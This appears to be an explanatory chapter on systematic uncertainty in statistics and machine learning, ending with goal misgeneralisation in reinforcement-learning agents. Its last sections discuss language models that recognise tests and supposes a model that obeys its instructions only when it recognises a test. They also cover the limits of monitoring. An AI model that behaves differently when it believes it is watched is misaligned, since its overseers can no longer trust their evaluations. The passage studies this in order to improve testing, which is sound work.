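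Training on the failures that a test exposes can be very effective. If the eye-screening model fails on the new camera, adding photographs from that camera to the training data supplies the missing information. But the camera then belongs to the training domain, so further photographs from it are ordinary held-out data, which can show only whether the repair worked for that camera. To learn whether the model now works on unfamiliar cameras in general, the developers need to test it on another camera that they have not used.

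## Reporting and deciding with the uncertainty that remains

Some systematic uncertainty usually remains even after better assumptions, new data and stress tests. The analyst has to state it in a form other people can act on.

### The error budget

An error budget lists each source of error and its size. Suppose an estimate has a systematic error with a standard deviation of 0.05, which the analyst took from a model-error term or a stress test. Its statistical error has a standard deviation of 1/√n after n examples. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the total is √(0.05² + 1/n):

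| Examples | Statistical error | Systematic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The first 2,000 examples bring the total error within 10% of its floor. Going from 10,000 examples to a million lowers it by only 2%, while halving the systematic error at 10,000 examples would lower it to 0.027. The systematic and statistical errors are equal at 400 examples. Beyond that, cutting the systematic error by a given percentage lowers the total more than cutting the statistical error by the same percentage.

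Statisticians call this adding the errors in quadrature. They do it because independent errors often partly cancel. Adding the two directly at 100 examples would give 0.150, which is a third too large unless both errors always point the same way.

One argument against combining the errors in quadrature is that 0.05 may not be a standard deviation. With 10,000 examples, quadrature gives a 95% interval of ±0.10, but ±0.07 is enough if 0.05 is the largest possible systematic error.

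A more serious problem is that the systematic error is the same every time, so averaging does not remove it, as with the scales from one factory. Someone who averaged 25 estimates from one model, each with a total error of 0.051, and treated the errors as independent would report an error of 0.010 instead of 0.050. The ±0.10 interval also contains the truth practically every time if the systematic error is actually 0.05, but practically never if it is 0.15. The 95% is how often such intervals contain the truth across many different systematic errors.

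It is best to report statistical and systematic uncertainty separately, for example as 0.62 ± 0.01 (statistical) ± 0.05 (systematic), and to say where the 0.05 came from and which other results share it. The two can then be added in quadrature for readers who need one number.

### How physicists' stated errors turned out

Estimating the size of a systematic error is partly a matter of judgement, and physics has a long record of such estimates. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff examined the historical measurements and recommended values of these constants. They found that physicists had consistently understated their errors, and that newer, more precise measurements often fell outside the old error bars.

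For example, in 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 km/s, give or take 4 km/s. The accepted value is 299,792 km/s, so his error was about four times his margin.

Henrion and Fischhoff used a "surprise index", the percentage of later results that lie more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the earlier result. If errors are Gaussian and their stated sizes are right, the index should be about 2%. It rises to about 12.5% if the true errors are 1.5 times as large as stated, and to about 25% if they are twice as large.

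Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, helps explain the record by noting that laboratories often based their stated error on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series, like repeated readings on the bathroom scale, cannot reveal an error that all the readings share.

Overconfidence extends beyond physicists. When people in psychological studies gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, 20% to 45% of the true values typically fell outside. If the errors were Gaussian, the ranges should have been roughly two to three times as wide.

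Underestimating the systematic error in the error budget matters more as the data grow. If the systematic error is really 0.10, the total error at 100 examples is 0.141 instead of 0.112, a modest difference. At 10,000 examples, it is 0.100 instead of 0.051, so the stated total is about half of what it should be.

Stating larger errors would prevent some surprises but make the results less useful. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) discusses whether evaluations of uncertainty should favour safety over precision, and presents contrasting answers. The record for physical constants does not provide a correction factor for learned models, but it is a good reason to calculate how a decision would change if the systematic error were two or three times the stated size.

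### Reporting a range

Sometimes the analyst can report every value that the data and stated assumptions allow, instead of guessing the size of the error. Economists call this *partial identification* and call the allowed values the *identified set*.

Suppose a clinic does not learn the outcome for 20% of its patients, and treatment succeeds for half of the others. If treatment failed for all the missing patients, the overall success rate would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and if it succeeded for all of them, the rate would be 0.60. The true rate could be anywhere in this range, and data from more patients would not narrow it if the same share of outcomes were missing.

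The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from around 1990. If the analyst observes a share p of the outcomes, those outcomes average m, and every outcome must lie between a and b, then the overall average satisfies

$$pm+(1-p)a\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[Y]\;\le\;pm+(1-p)b$$

The width of the range is (1 − p)(b − a), which does not depend on the sample size. Only more complete data or further assumptions can reduce it. If the clinic assumes that dropouts succeed no more often than other patients, the range becomes 0.40 to 0.50. If it assumes that they succeed equally often, the range shrinks to the single value 0.50. The clinic cannot test either assumption with its data, so a good report gives the range under each and lets readers decide which to accept.

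The same approach works for a classifier whose users don't know how common each class is. Duarte and colleagues point out that a classifier's probabilities depend on the class shares in its training data, and that Bayes' theorem can adjust them to the true shares if the user knows those. Suppose a classifier trained on equal shares gives an event a 90% chance of being signal, or odds of 9 to 1. The correct probability is 8% if signal events make up 1% of the real data, and 50% if they make up 10%. A user who knows only that the share is between 1% and 10% should report a range of 8% to 50%.

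#### Adding the statistical error

The clinic also has to estimate the ends of its range from a finite sample. An analyst could extend each end by 1.96 standard errors to cover the whole range 95% of the time. Imbens and Manski (2004) instead give confidence intervals designed to cover the true value, not necessarily the whole range, with 95% probability. The true value cannot be near both ends of a wide range, so only one end is likely to miss it, and extending each end by 1.645 standard errors is enough. As the range narrows to a point, the multiplier rises to 1.96.

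| Patients | 95% interval if dropouts are assumed to be like other patients | Imbens–Manski 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.489 to 0.511 | 0.392 to 0.608 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.399 to 0.601 |

The first interval shrinks towards a point because of an assumption about the dropouts. The second shrinks towards the range from 0.40 to 0.60.

#### Why Bayesian answers keep depending on the prior

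Bayesian analysts who start from different priors still disagree here with unlimited data, though enough data usually brings them to agreement. Suppose one analyst considers every success rate among dropouts equally likely, and another is sure that the rate is between 0.4 and 0.6. The data provide no basis for choosing between these priors. Even with unlimited data on the other patients, the first analyst's 95% interval for the overall rate is 0.405 to 0.595, and the second's is 0.481 to 0.519.

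Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that in large samples, frequentist confidence sets generally extend beyond the ends of the estimated identified set, while the smallest Bayesian credible sets leave out parts of it. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that the posterior vanishes exponentially fast outside the identified set but, under certain conditions, stays above a positive constant inside it. The data rule out values outside the set, but the prior determines how probability is distributed among the remaining values.

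A Bayesian report should therefore state the identified set alongside the posterior, so readers can see how much of the precision comes from the prior. *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2016) belongs to a line of work on inferring the set itself. In the clinic's case, the data determine the ends of the set, so analysts with different priors would come to agree on them.

### Hidden confounding

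Estimating a treatment's effect always involves missing outcomes, because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have done without the treatment. Suppose doctors give a drug to half of their patients, and 60% of the treated patients recover, compared with 40% of the others. The drug appears to raise the probability of recovery by 0.20, but the doctors may have chosen patients who were likely to recover anyway. A hidden factor that influences both treatment and outcome is called a confounder.

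Without any assumption about how doctors chose who got the drug, the recovery rate is between 0.30 and 0.80 if everyone took it and between 0.20 and 0.70 if nobody did. The effect is therefore between −0.40 and 0.60. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so the analyst needs an assumption to learn even whether the drug helps.

A *sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on hidden confounding and shows how the answer changes as the limit is relaxed. In *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) assume that hidden factors raise or lower a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ from the odds implied by the patient's recorded characteristics.

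In the example, Γ = 2 means that untreated patients, had they taken the drug, would have recovered at least half as often as treated patients did, and failed to recover at least half as often. Their recovery rate would then be between 0.30 and 0.80. The same reasoning for treated patients gives these ranges:

| Limit on hidden confounding | Possible effect of the drug |
|---|---|
| Γ = 1 (none) | 0.20 |
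| Γ = 1.5 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Γ = 2 | −0.10 to 0.40 |
| No limit | −0.40 to 0.60 |

The range reaches zero at Γ = 1.5, so a hidden factor that multiplies the odds of treatment by 1.5 could explain the whole apparent benefit. The data cannot determine Γ, but the analyst can judge whether such a factor is plausible by checking how much recorded factors such as age change the odds.

In this example, the formula that Jesson and colleagues use gives a wider range, −0.14 to 0.50 for Γ = 2, because it does not require the assumed chances of treatment to average to the 50% observed in the data.

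Their main contribution is a single interval that covers both this range and the model's own uncertainty. They train an ensemble, calculate the lower and upper limits of the effect, $\underline\tau$ and $\overline\tau$, for each member ω, and report

$$\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_\omega[\underline\tau]-2\,\mathrm{sd}_\omega[\underline\tau],\;\;\mathbb{E}_\omega[\overline\tau]+2\,\mathrm{sd}_\omega[\overline\tau]\;\Big]$$

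The distance between the two averages reflects hidden confounding and remains however many patients the study includes. The two standard deviations reflect disagreement within the ensemble, which should shrink as the study adds similar patients, both treated and untreated. As the data grow, the interval therefore converges to the limits for the chosen Γ instead of to a single effect. If doctors never treat patients of a certain kind, more records will not show how treatment would affect them. The interval will then be wide enough only if the models in the ensemble disagree about those patients, and they may not.

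Jesson and colleagues also tested what happens when an analyst chooses the wrong Γ. They simulated studies of 1,000 patients and treated a patient only if the whole interval favoured treatment. Their score compares the results with those of the best possible decisions, and lower is better. When the true Γ was about 4.5, assuming 1.6 raised the score from 0.13 to 3.99. When the true Γ was 1.6, assuming 4.5 raised it only from 0.07 to 0.38. Assuming too much confounding was the safer error here, though it would be less safe where leaving patients untreated does serious harm.

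### Conformal prediction

If a user needs an interval for the next outcome, and that outcome comes from the same source as past ones, the model's past errors can set the width. *Conformal prediction* does this with a guarantee that holds even for a badly misspecified model. Haußmann and colleagues describe its simplest version in five steps:

1. Divide the examples into a training set and a calibration set.
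2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. Choose a score for how badly a prediction misses, such as the absolute error.
4. Calculate the score for every calibration example and find the value that slightly more than the desired share of them do not exceed. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest score.
5. For a new input, report all outcomes whose score would not exceed that value. With absolute errors, this is the prediction plus or minus the value.

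The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

For the straight line fitted to the parabola, with noise of 0.1 and a large calibration set, the 90% interval is the prediction ±0.205. The interval is wide enough because the calibration errors include the line's bias as well as the noise. More calibration data would not narrow it. But the 90% is an average over inputs between 0 and 1, and coverage at a particular input can differ a great deal:

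| Input | Share of outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 0% |

As Haußmann and colleagues note, no method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution. The complete failure at x = 2 instead occurs because this input could never have appeared in the calibration set.

#### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit the damage when the data are not exchangeable. If the examples are independent and the target is 1 − α, then

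$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{TV}(Z_i,Z_{n+1})$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the i-th calibration example and that of the new case. The analyst chooses the weights $\tilde w_i$ in advance, giving more to examples likely to resemble the new case. Ordinary conformal prediction weights all calibration examples equally.

Suppose conditions drift, so that each step back in time adds at most 0.0001 to the distance. With 2,000 equally weighted examples, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 20 percentage points. Reducing the weights by 1% with each step back lowers this limit to 2 points. But the interval then depends mainly on the most recent few hundred examples, so its width is less stable.

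Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on two and a half years of records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a 90% target, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of outcomes, and much less during a long stretch in the middle. Weighting recent data more heavily raised coverage to about 89%. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so drift in the data had caused the shortfall. In another test, they used US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote elsewhere, and the ordinary method covered only 74% of counties.

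If all the calibration examples come from one distribution and the new case comes from another, the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between them, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025). This bound does not depend on the size of the calibration set. According to the same paper, the distance is impractical to estimate without knowing the two probability densities, so a user can rarely calculate the bound. Barber and colleagues add that if the new distribution bears no resemblance to the old one, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

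An analyst who reports a conformal interval should name the source and dates of the calibration data, because the stated coverage applies to the conditions under which those data were collected.

### Choosing what to do

A user who has a range instead of a single number can still make a decision. There are broadly four options.

#### Abstain

Jesson and colleagues propose withholding a treatment recommendation when the interval for the treatment's effect includes zero. The case could then go to an expert, or the patient could receive a safe default treatment. In their test on partly simulated data about infants, with one confounder hidden, withholding more of the uncertain recommendations lowered the error rate among the rest. The error rate fell most when the interval accounted for both hidden confounding and the model's own uncertainty.

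Passing a case to an expert helps if the expert has information the model lacks. A doctor may see how ill a patient looks, which could be the confounder missing from the records. If the expert has only the same records, abstaining only changes who guesses. A default action also has consequences, so the user should compare its likely results with those of the model's recommendation.

#### Restrict the domain

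A user can restrict the model to inputs that its data support, such as those between 0 and 1 in the parabola example. This works if someone checks each input and has an alternative for those that the restriction excludes.

The stated coverage may not hold in a narrower domain. If a user applied the straight line only to inputs between 0.9 and 1, its 90% intervals would contain 79% of outcomes. The analyst has to recalibrate with examples from that domain.

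#### Choose an option that is acceptable across the range

Suppose the clinic's existing programme succeeds for 45% of patients and the new one for somewhere between 40% and 60%. If the clinic can accept any rate above 35%, it can adopt the new programme without knowing more. If it wants the best guaranteed result, it should keep the existing one, whose 45% beats the new programme's worst case of 40%.

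A third rule is to minimize the largest regret, meaning the most the clinic could lose by not having chosen the better programme:

| Choice | Success rate if the new programme's true rate is 40% | Success rate if it is 60% | Largest regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing programme for everyone | 45% | 45% | 15 |
| New programme for everyone | 40% | 60% | 5 |
| New programme for three-quarters of patients | 41.25% | 56.25% | 3.75 |

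The rules lead to different choices because they treat bad outcomes differently, and no amount of data can settle which rule is right. The clinic should choose its rule before it sees which programme the rule favours. Splitting the patients gives the smallest regret, and if the clinic assigns them at random and records every outcome, it will also learn which programme is better.

#### Pay for new information

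New information is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. If the existing programme succeeded for 35% of patients, the new one would be better across the whole range, so narrowing the range would not change the decision.

With the existing programme at 45%, what happened to the dropouts does matter. Enrolling more patients with the same dropout rate would leave the range at 0.40 to 0.60. Instead, the clinic could pick 100 dropouts at random and find out what happened to all of them. This would estimate the dropouts' success rate with a standard error of at most 0.05. Since dropouts are a fifth of all patients, this error would add at most 0.01 to the standard error of the overall rate.

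The table also gives an upper limit on the benefit of tracing the dropouts. If the clinic would otherwise give the new programme to its next 1,000 patients, knowing the true rate could prevent at most 50 failures. If it would otherwise keep the existing programme, knowing the rate could prevent at most 150. The clinic can compare these numbers with the cost of tracing 100 people, which will be higher if some of them are hard to find. If it traces only 80 of the 100, the range for the success rate among all dropouts is still 20 points wide, but the range for the overall success rate shrinks from 20 points to 4.

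## A worked case: human preferences and the goals a model has learned

Analysts usually infer people's preferences and a trained model's goals from behaviour, but behaviour alone can leave both unidentifiable.

### What people want

Software meant to serve people's preferences can try to learn them by watching what people do. Researchers represent the preferences as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Since people make mistakes, researchers also need an account of how people turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this account a *planner*. It covers all of a person's skills, habits and biases.

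Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the hand). She calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and judge from his confidence that he has the better cards.

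The analyst could learn more by watching Alice in hands where she has seen Bob's cards:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | Original hand | Hand she knows she would win | Hand she knows she would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Best action for her goal, judging by the cards | Call | Call | Fold |
| Bob to win | Best action for her goal, judging by Bob's manner | Call | Fold | Call |
| Bob to win | Worst action for her goal, judging by the cards | Call | Call | Fold |
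| Nothing | Fixed habits | Call | Call | Fold |

If Alice calls when she knows she would win, she is not a competent player who wants Bob to win. But she could want Bob to win and always choose the worst action for that goal, or she could want nothing and follow fixed habits. Both explanations predict the same play in every hand as the explanation that she is competent and wants money.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is short because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour. They assume the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person for longer or in new situations could not help.

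Acting on the wrong answer can lead to a large loss. Suppose calling is worth 100 points more than folding if Alice wants money, and 100 points less if she wants Bob to win. An assistant that always calls for her loses nothing in the first case and 100 points in the second. One that tosses a coin loses 50 points on average in either case, and no strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which says that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. This is because the losses under a reward function and its exact opposite add up to the gap between the best and worst results.

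#### Why the simplest explanation need not be right

A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so this program cannot be much shorter than the shortest one for the behaviour alone. The explanation that Alice wants nothing and follows fixed habits is therefore one of the simplest, because it needs only the program for her behaviour and a few extra lines. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds very little to the program's length, so "wants money and plays well" is about as simple as "wants Bob to win and plays as badly as possible".

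A realistic account of a person is probably longer. It would have to include, for example, how much seeing an irrelevant number changes what the person will then pay for wine, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone does not provide this detail, because people disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person may change their mind. They present this part of their argument as a conjecture. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program.

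If the conjecture is correct, a preference for simplicity favours wrong answers. Under the usual form of this preference, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. A realistic account that is 20 bits longer than the fixed-habits explanation would start out about a million times less probable. Observing more behaviour could not change those odds, because both explanations predict all of it equally well.

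#### Assumptions and evidence that help

The analyst therefore has to make assumptions about which preferences are plausible or what counts as a sensible decision, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. For instance, assuming that people usually choose better than chance by their own standards would rule out the reversed explanation. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, which suggests they already share such assumptions.

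A common assumption in this field is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of each option's value. This can be badly wrong. Suppose someone stays up with a phone on 90% of nights and regrets it every morning. With the noise scale set to 1, the phone's estimated value is ln 9, or about 2.2 units, higher than that of sleep. The standard error is 0.33 after 100 nights and 0.033 after 10,000. If the regret reflects what the person really wants, more data makes the analyst more confident in an estimate with the wrong sign.

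Asking the person provides a different kind of evidence, but the analyst then has to decide when to believe the answer over the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which the order of questions affected how people assessed their own values.

Knowing how someone reaches a decision would help more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice follows one of two short programs. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program would reveal what she wants, if its variables mean what their names suggest. The signals in a human brain are not labelled, so an analyst would first have to work out what they represent.

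### What each kind of preference data determines

The problem becomes easier if the analyst knows how people choose. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume this, along with unlimited data, and work out what each kind of data leaves open. These are some of their results:

| Data | What unlimited data leave open |
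|---|---|
| The best actions in every situation | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisily rational choices in every situation | Cancelling bonuses; how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Cancelling bonuses that are equal at every starting point; rewards for events that can never be reached |
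| Noiseless comparisons of parts of histories | At least the scale of the reward, and rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories | Only rewards for impossible events |

A *cancelling bonus* (the technical term is potential shaping) gives a person extra reward for entering a state and takes it away again when they leave. If Φ(s) is the bonus for state s, and γ is the factor by which rewards lose value with each step into the future, the new reward for moving from s to s′ is

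$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a complete history, each bonus cancels except the one for the starting state. The total reward of every history from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best way to behave stays the same.

Noisy comparisons reveal more about preferences than perfect ones. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, with noise of size 1, people choose an option that is better by 1 unit 73% of the time and an option that is better by 2 units 88% of the time. The percentages therefore show how much better the option is. Someone who never makes mistakes chooses the better option every time in both cases, so their choices show only that it is better.

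Knowing only the order of a person's preferences is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. The rewards could be 10, 6 and 0, or 10, 2 and 0. A gamble with equal chances of A and C has an expected reward of 5 in both cases, so the person should choose B in the first case and the gamble in the second. Noisy comparisons can reveal how strong the preferences are, but Skalse and colleagues emphasise that this depends on knowing the exact form of the noise, and real people are unlikely to match the assumed form exactly.

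#### Comparisons of a language model's answers

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, then train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The usual reward model gives each answer a score, and the predicted probability that someone prefers answer A depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change these probabilities. The comparisons therefore show which answer to a prompt is better, but not whether any of the answers is good.

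Pooling different people's answers can hide whether they disagree. Suppose 60% of all choices favour a short answer over a long one. Everyone might slightly prefer the short answer and choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose it while the rest always choose the long one. If each person chooses only once, adding a million more people would not distinguish these explanations, but asking each person twice would. People in the divided population would always give the same answer both times, while those who share a slight preference would do so only 52% of the time, if their two choices are independent.

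The distinction affects what the developer should do. Letting users choose the length could satisfy everyone if people are divided, but it would make little difference if everyone is nearly indifferent.

### When a partly known reward is enough

Skalse and colleagues point out that an analyst does not need to identify the true reward function if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Most of the data sources they study provide enough information to find the best behaviour in the environment the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, as the gamble between A and C shows.

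This can stop being true when the environment changes, even if the person's preferences stay the same. Suppose a courier can take a road that is jammed on half of all days, or stay at the depot, which is worth 0. The courier's noisily rational choices show that the road is worth 1 unit on average. The reward could be 3 for a clear trip and −1 for a jammed one, or the other way round if the courier likes listening to the radio in traffic. Then roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 90%. The road is now worth −0.6 under the first reward function, which makes staying at the depot the better choice, and 2.6 under the second, which makes driving better.

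Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. If a data source reveals only an action's average reward, and the probabilities of the action's outcomes change, the learned reward can give that action any value in the new environment. The theorem places no limit on the size of rewards. If the analyst knows that each trip is worth between −5 and 5, however, the road's value after the roadworks must be between −2.2 and 4.2. This range is an identified set, like the clinic's range of success rates. If the only alternative to the road is worth −3, the analyst can recommend the road without knowing more.

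If the decision does depend on the missing information, asking the courier to compare clear and jammed trips would supply it. Watching the courier on days with a different chance of jams would also work, because it gives a second equation for the two unknown rewards. Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest combining data from several environments. They find that most data sources in a single environment leave similar uncertainties about the reward, so adding another source may help less than expected.

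These remedies still rely on the analyst knowing how the courier chooses. If they get that wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, and data from more environments cannot fully resolve it.

### What a trained agent pursues

With a trained model, the analyst knows which reward its developers used, but not what the model will pursue in new conditions. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 different levels using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. The agent earned reward only for collecting the coin.

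They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still got past the obstacles, but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, when an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. "Goal" here means only a description that predicts the agent's behaviour well, and the network need not contain an explicit representation of it.

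In the original levels, going to the coin and going to the right earn the same reward, so training on more of them cannot favour either behaviour. Which one the network adopts depends on which it learns more easily. In another test, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, although nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape was the right choice.

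#### A few altered levels

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As the share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often. One reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post announcing the work, estimated from the chart that altering 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. An agent that dies early cannot run past the coin to the end, so the chart may slightly overstate the improvement.

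Varying the coin's position within a narrow range during training can be enough to separate the two goals, because an agent that only runs right may miss a coin even slightly away from the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found a way to learn more from rare altered levels. The training program estimates the agent's regret on each level, which here means how far its score falls short of the best possible score, and chooses high-regret levels more often. In one maze, the cheese is nearly always in the same corner. An agent that always goes to that corner has no regret on ordinary levels but high regret on altered levels, where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program chooses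 altered levels more often. When 1% of the available levels were altered, every regret-based method trained the agent to find the cheese, but choosing levels at random did not. Some regret-based methods succeeded with even fewer altered levels.

This makes altered levels much more valuable than their share of the data suggests, like the rare presses of button 1. But the method needs some altered levels to start with. If the cheese were in the corner of every level, an agent that always went there would have no regret, so the program could not detect the problem.

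#### What to measure

Counting the coins an agent gets is a poor test of whether it is trying to get them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent kept moving right even after it had passed the coin, and it may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding obstacles. A better test would place the coin where an agent has to leave its usual path to reach it.

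More detailed tests can also show that "reach the end" is not quite the right description. One part of the agent chooses actions, and another estimates how much reward will follow. Koch and colleagues found that these estimates were much higher near the end wall, while the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the estimates were highest just before the wall. The part that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the other part had learned to assign high value to the wall. Ordinary levels could not distinguish either from the intended goal.

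Other work has looked for general patterns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the different one in new conditions. This statement does not give the probability of that outcome. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies that question experimentally, using over 100 training procedures and more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each, to try to predict an agent's behaviour from how its developers trained it. If such predictions become reliable, they could help developers decide which altered conditions to add to training, but they would still need checking on new kinds of agent.

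### Tests that a language model may recognise

Koch and colleagues could answer their question by moving the coin. Changing the situation may not be enough with a language model, because the model may also recognise that it is being tested. "Recognise" here means only that the model's behaviour depends on signs of a test, such as an invented company, unusually tidy files or an obvious opportunity to break a rule, whether or not the model mentions them.

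Suppose a developer considers two hypotheses about a model. Under the first, the model always follows its instructions. Under the second, it follows them whenever it recognises a test, but breaks them 5% of the time otherwise. If the model recognises every test, both hypotheses predict a perfect record, so the developer cannot tell from these tests how it will behave in real use.

If the model recognises only some tests, the rest provide evidence. This table shows how many runs without a failure the developer would need to rule out the second hypothesis at 95% confidence:

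| Share of tests the model recognises | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 90% | 598 |
| 99% | 5,990 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

A developer therefore needs to report the share of tests the model recognised as well as the number of runs. If two developers each reported 600 clean runs, but one model recognised 90% of its tests and the other 99%, only the first result would rule out a 5% failure rate in unrecognised situations. The recognised share is difficult to estimate. Asking the model whether a situation is a test, or searching its written reasoning for mentions of testing, can miss recognition that affects its actions but doesn't appear in its text. These methods can also overcount, since a model may mention the possibility of a test without changing what it does.

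Tests that the model does not recognise must also resemble the situations that matter. A developer might make tests harder to recognise by removing the incentive to break a rule, but those tests would no longer show what the model does when that incentive is present. Recorded requests from real users are a better starting point. But if the model can send emails or delete files, the test has to simulate the results of those actions, and the model may recognise the simulation.

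#### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research, which studies a network's internal activity, could provide evidence that does not depend on the model's visible behaviour. A developer could look for an internal signal that is stronger in tests than in real use, weaken it, and rerun the tests. Suppose the model breaks its instructions in 1 of 1,000 normal test runs, but in 50 of 1,000 when the signal is weakened. The developer would then have a strong reason to distrust the original result. To check that the intervention had not simply damaged the model, the developer should also weaken unrelated signals by the same amount and see whether failures rise as much.

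The developer still has to work out what the signal represents. It might respond to fiction or unusual wording rather than to tests. Alice's program poses the same problem, because it shows what she wants only if its variables mean what their names suggest. If weakening the signal changes nothing, the developer may have found the wrong signal, or only one of several.

An earlier study applied interpretability tools to an agent trained on ordinary levels of the game CoinRun and seemed to show that the agent valued the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin in other places, the coin generally no longer raised the agent's estimates of future reward. Jacob Hilton commented that the altered levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, so moving the coin may not explain the whole change. Even so, an interpretation that is correct in the training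 domain may not hold outside it, so developers should check their interpretations under the conditions they want to draw conclusions about.

#### Watching real use

Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, as long as it leaves no signs that the model can respond to. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. If they would notice half of all failures, the failure rate is below about 0.06% with 95% confidence. The developer can estimate what fraction of failures reviewers notice by secretly adding examples of known failures to the conversations they review.

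But monitoring finds failures only after they happen, and it provides little evidence about rare situations. If a serious opportunity to do harm arises in one of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Developers could then infer almost nothing from the 0.06% limit about what the model does when such an opportunity arises. They can create those situations in tests, but the model may recognise that it is being tested, so developers also need evidence from inside the model or restrictions on what it can do in real use.
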